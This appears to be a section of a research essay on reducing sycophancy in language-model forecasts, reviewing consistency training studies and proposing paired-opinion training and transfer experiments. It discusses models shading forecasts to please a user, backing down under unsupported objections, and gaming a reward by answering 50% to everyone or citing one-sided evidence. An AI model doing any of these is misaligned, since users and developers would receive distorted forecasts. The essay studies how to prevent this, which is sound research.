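In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a user's preference for a wrong answer to each question and trained the model to give its original answers. This reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash without making them less accurate. Training the models to match their earlier internal activity instead of their earlier answers worked about equally well. Answers from an older, weaker model were generally a worse training target, so a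 developer should generate new ones with the model being trained.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses similar pairs, in which a "teacher" sees the plain question and a "student" sees it with a user's argument for a wrong answer. In both studies, the user in the training examples always favours a wrong answer, so a model could learn to treat a user's opinion as evidence that the opinion is wrong. It might then give the sceptical minister a higher forecast than it gives anyone else.

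Training a model to be consistent doesn't guarantee that it will forecast independently of the asker's wishes, either. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of such training, cites experiments in which the training amplified sycophancy in models built for the test.

A model can learn to agree with users' mistakes if the users in its training data are always right. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems that users had solved correctly, and it learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Telling the model during training that the user was correct mostly reduced this, probably because the model then had less reason to conclude that users in general are right.

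Atwell and colleagues came closest to training the kind of model the minister needs. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to revise its probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, given its own earlier estimates. Before training, a user's stated belief moved the model's estimate by 1.16 in log odds. Two versions of the training reduced this shift to 0.78 and 0.70, which would lower a 45% forecast to 27% and 29%, respectively. The minister's remark justifies lowering the forecast only to 40%.

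The first version of the training mainly changed whose beliefs shifted the model's answers. The extra shift when a belief was the user's own fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards a stranger's belief rose from about zero to 0.66. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times, the total shift rose from 0.51 before this training to 0.77 after it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose penalizing agreement in the reward just enough to stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. Their definition of sycophancy covers agreement with false beliefs, and nobody will know until 2030 whether the minister's belief is false.

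### Paired prompts with opposite views

A developer could combine these ideas with training on resolved events. The developer would write each question in three versions, from a sceptic, an enthusiast and someone with no opinion, and score all the forecasts against the same outcome. Researchers don't appear to have tried this, so what follows is a proposal.

The outcome score would penalise large errors, such as answering 15% to please a sceptic when the right forecast is 40%. But if the sceptic's remark justified lowering the forecast from 45% to 40%, ignoring it would add only 0.0025 to the average Brier score, which would be almost impossible to detect among noisy outcomes. Scoring could therefore teach a model not to give in, but it would be a poor way to teach how far a remark should move a forecast.

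If the developer assigned opinions at random, the model would do best to ignore them all, including the informed ones. To avoid this, the developer could attach "I think it's hype" to 40% of the questions where the event happened and 50% of those where it didn't. The remark would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the same as estimated earlier for the minister. Other askers would report facts, such as a failed tender, that should change the forecast more.

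The developer could also add the mirrored-asker test to the reward. The model would be penalised if its answers to the sceptic and the enthusiast differed by more than their remarks justify, or by too little when the two report opposite facts. The outcome score would still be necessary, because a model could avoid the first penalty by telling everyone 50%.

If training compares forecasts within a group, a model that tells the sceptic 15% on every attempt learns nothing, because every forecast earns the same reward and all the advantages are zero. Consistency training avoids this by supplying a better answer from the version of the question without an opinion. It would make sense to start with consistency training, then train on outcomes once the sceptic's version produces a range of forecasts.

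If Yao and colleagues are right about why models back down when asked "Are you sure?", training needs separate examples for that habit. AlphaBet's repeated forecasts suggest a format. Between two forecasts, the trainer could give the model either an objection with no new evidence or a real piece of news, then score both forecasts. The model would lose points if it gave way to the objection or ignored the news.

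None of this would stop a model from giving an honest forecast of 40% and then citing only failed pilot projects to explain it. The forecast is easy to score, but the choice of examples would need a separate check.

### Whether the skill would carry over

The minister is asking about three years from now, but the longest questions in the scoring-rule comparison looked only 90 days ahead. Some results suggest that the training helps with other kinds of questions. The model in *Future-as-Label* was trained on questions written by software and improved even more on questions written by people. AlphaBet's model also improved on a second benchmark, FutureX, where its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. However, both tests used events in the fairly near future.

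Damani and colleagues also tested their trained model on less similar tasks. Its calibration error was 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets. On those sets, the untrained model had an error of 0.40, and a model rewarded only for correct answers had an error of 0.46. If forecasting behaves similarly, a model trained on news would be better calibrated than an untrained one on questions about 2029, but much worse calibrated than its test results suggest.

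Training on news could make forecasts about AI worse. Only 27% of the training events in the scoring-rule comparison happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Low probabilities suit questions like whether a government will sign something by March, but on AI benchmarks, forecasters have more often been too cautious. Long forecasts also depend on whether a trend will continue, and a model can't learn much about that from events a few weeks away.

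Developers could get feedback on long-term questions by rewarding a model for predicting market prices, which change long before the outcome is known. Xu and colleagues point out that prices also reflect thin trading and herding, so the model would learn the market's mistakes too, including any tendency to underestimate AI.

Turtel and colleagues told their models to act as forecasting analysts, gave them summaries of relevant news, and asked for a number in a fixed format. The minister instead supplies an opinion and a contract, and demands a one-word answer. A model might forecast well when prompted as an analyst but return to its usual way of answering in a conversation like the minister's, particularly if the developer does preference training last.

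An experiment could separate these possibilities. A developer would make four versions of one model: one with no extra training, one trained on resolved events, one trained on paired opinions, and one trained on both. All four would then go through the same preference training. Testers would ask each version new questions, posing each question twice, once in the forecasting format and once inside a minister's message with two contracts and their prices. If a version gives a probability of 40% in the first and 15% in the second, its skill hasn't carried over, and testers can tell this without waiting for the outcome.

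The longer horizon is harder to test. Simulated worlds are an easy place to start, because a developer can train a model on questions a few turns ahead and test it on questions 150 turns ahead. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, models underestimated rapid growth at that distance. If training on short-range questions reduced this error, that would be good evidence that the skill transfers to longer horizons. If the error grew, the model would have learned that change is usually slow.

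A test on real events requires a model trained on no recent text. A developer could pretrain a model on text from before 2019, train it on short-range questions from that year, and then ask it to forecast events at the end of 2022 as if it were January 2020. The pandemic would affect many of the answers at once, so the experiment would need several starting years, each with its own model. The experiment would be expensive, and the models would be weaker than current ones. But if the training helped at 90 days and not at three years, the developer would know to trust it only for short-range questions, such as whether a supplier will submit a claims system for audit next spring.
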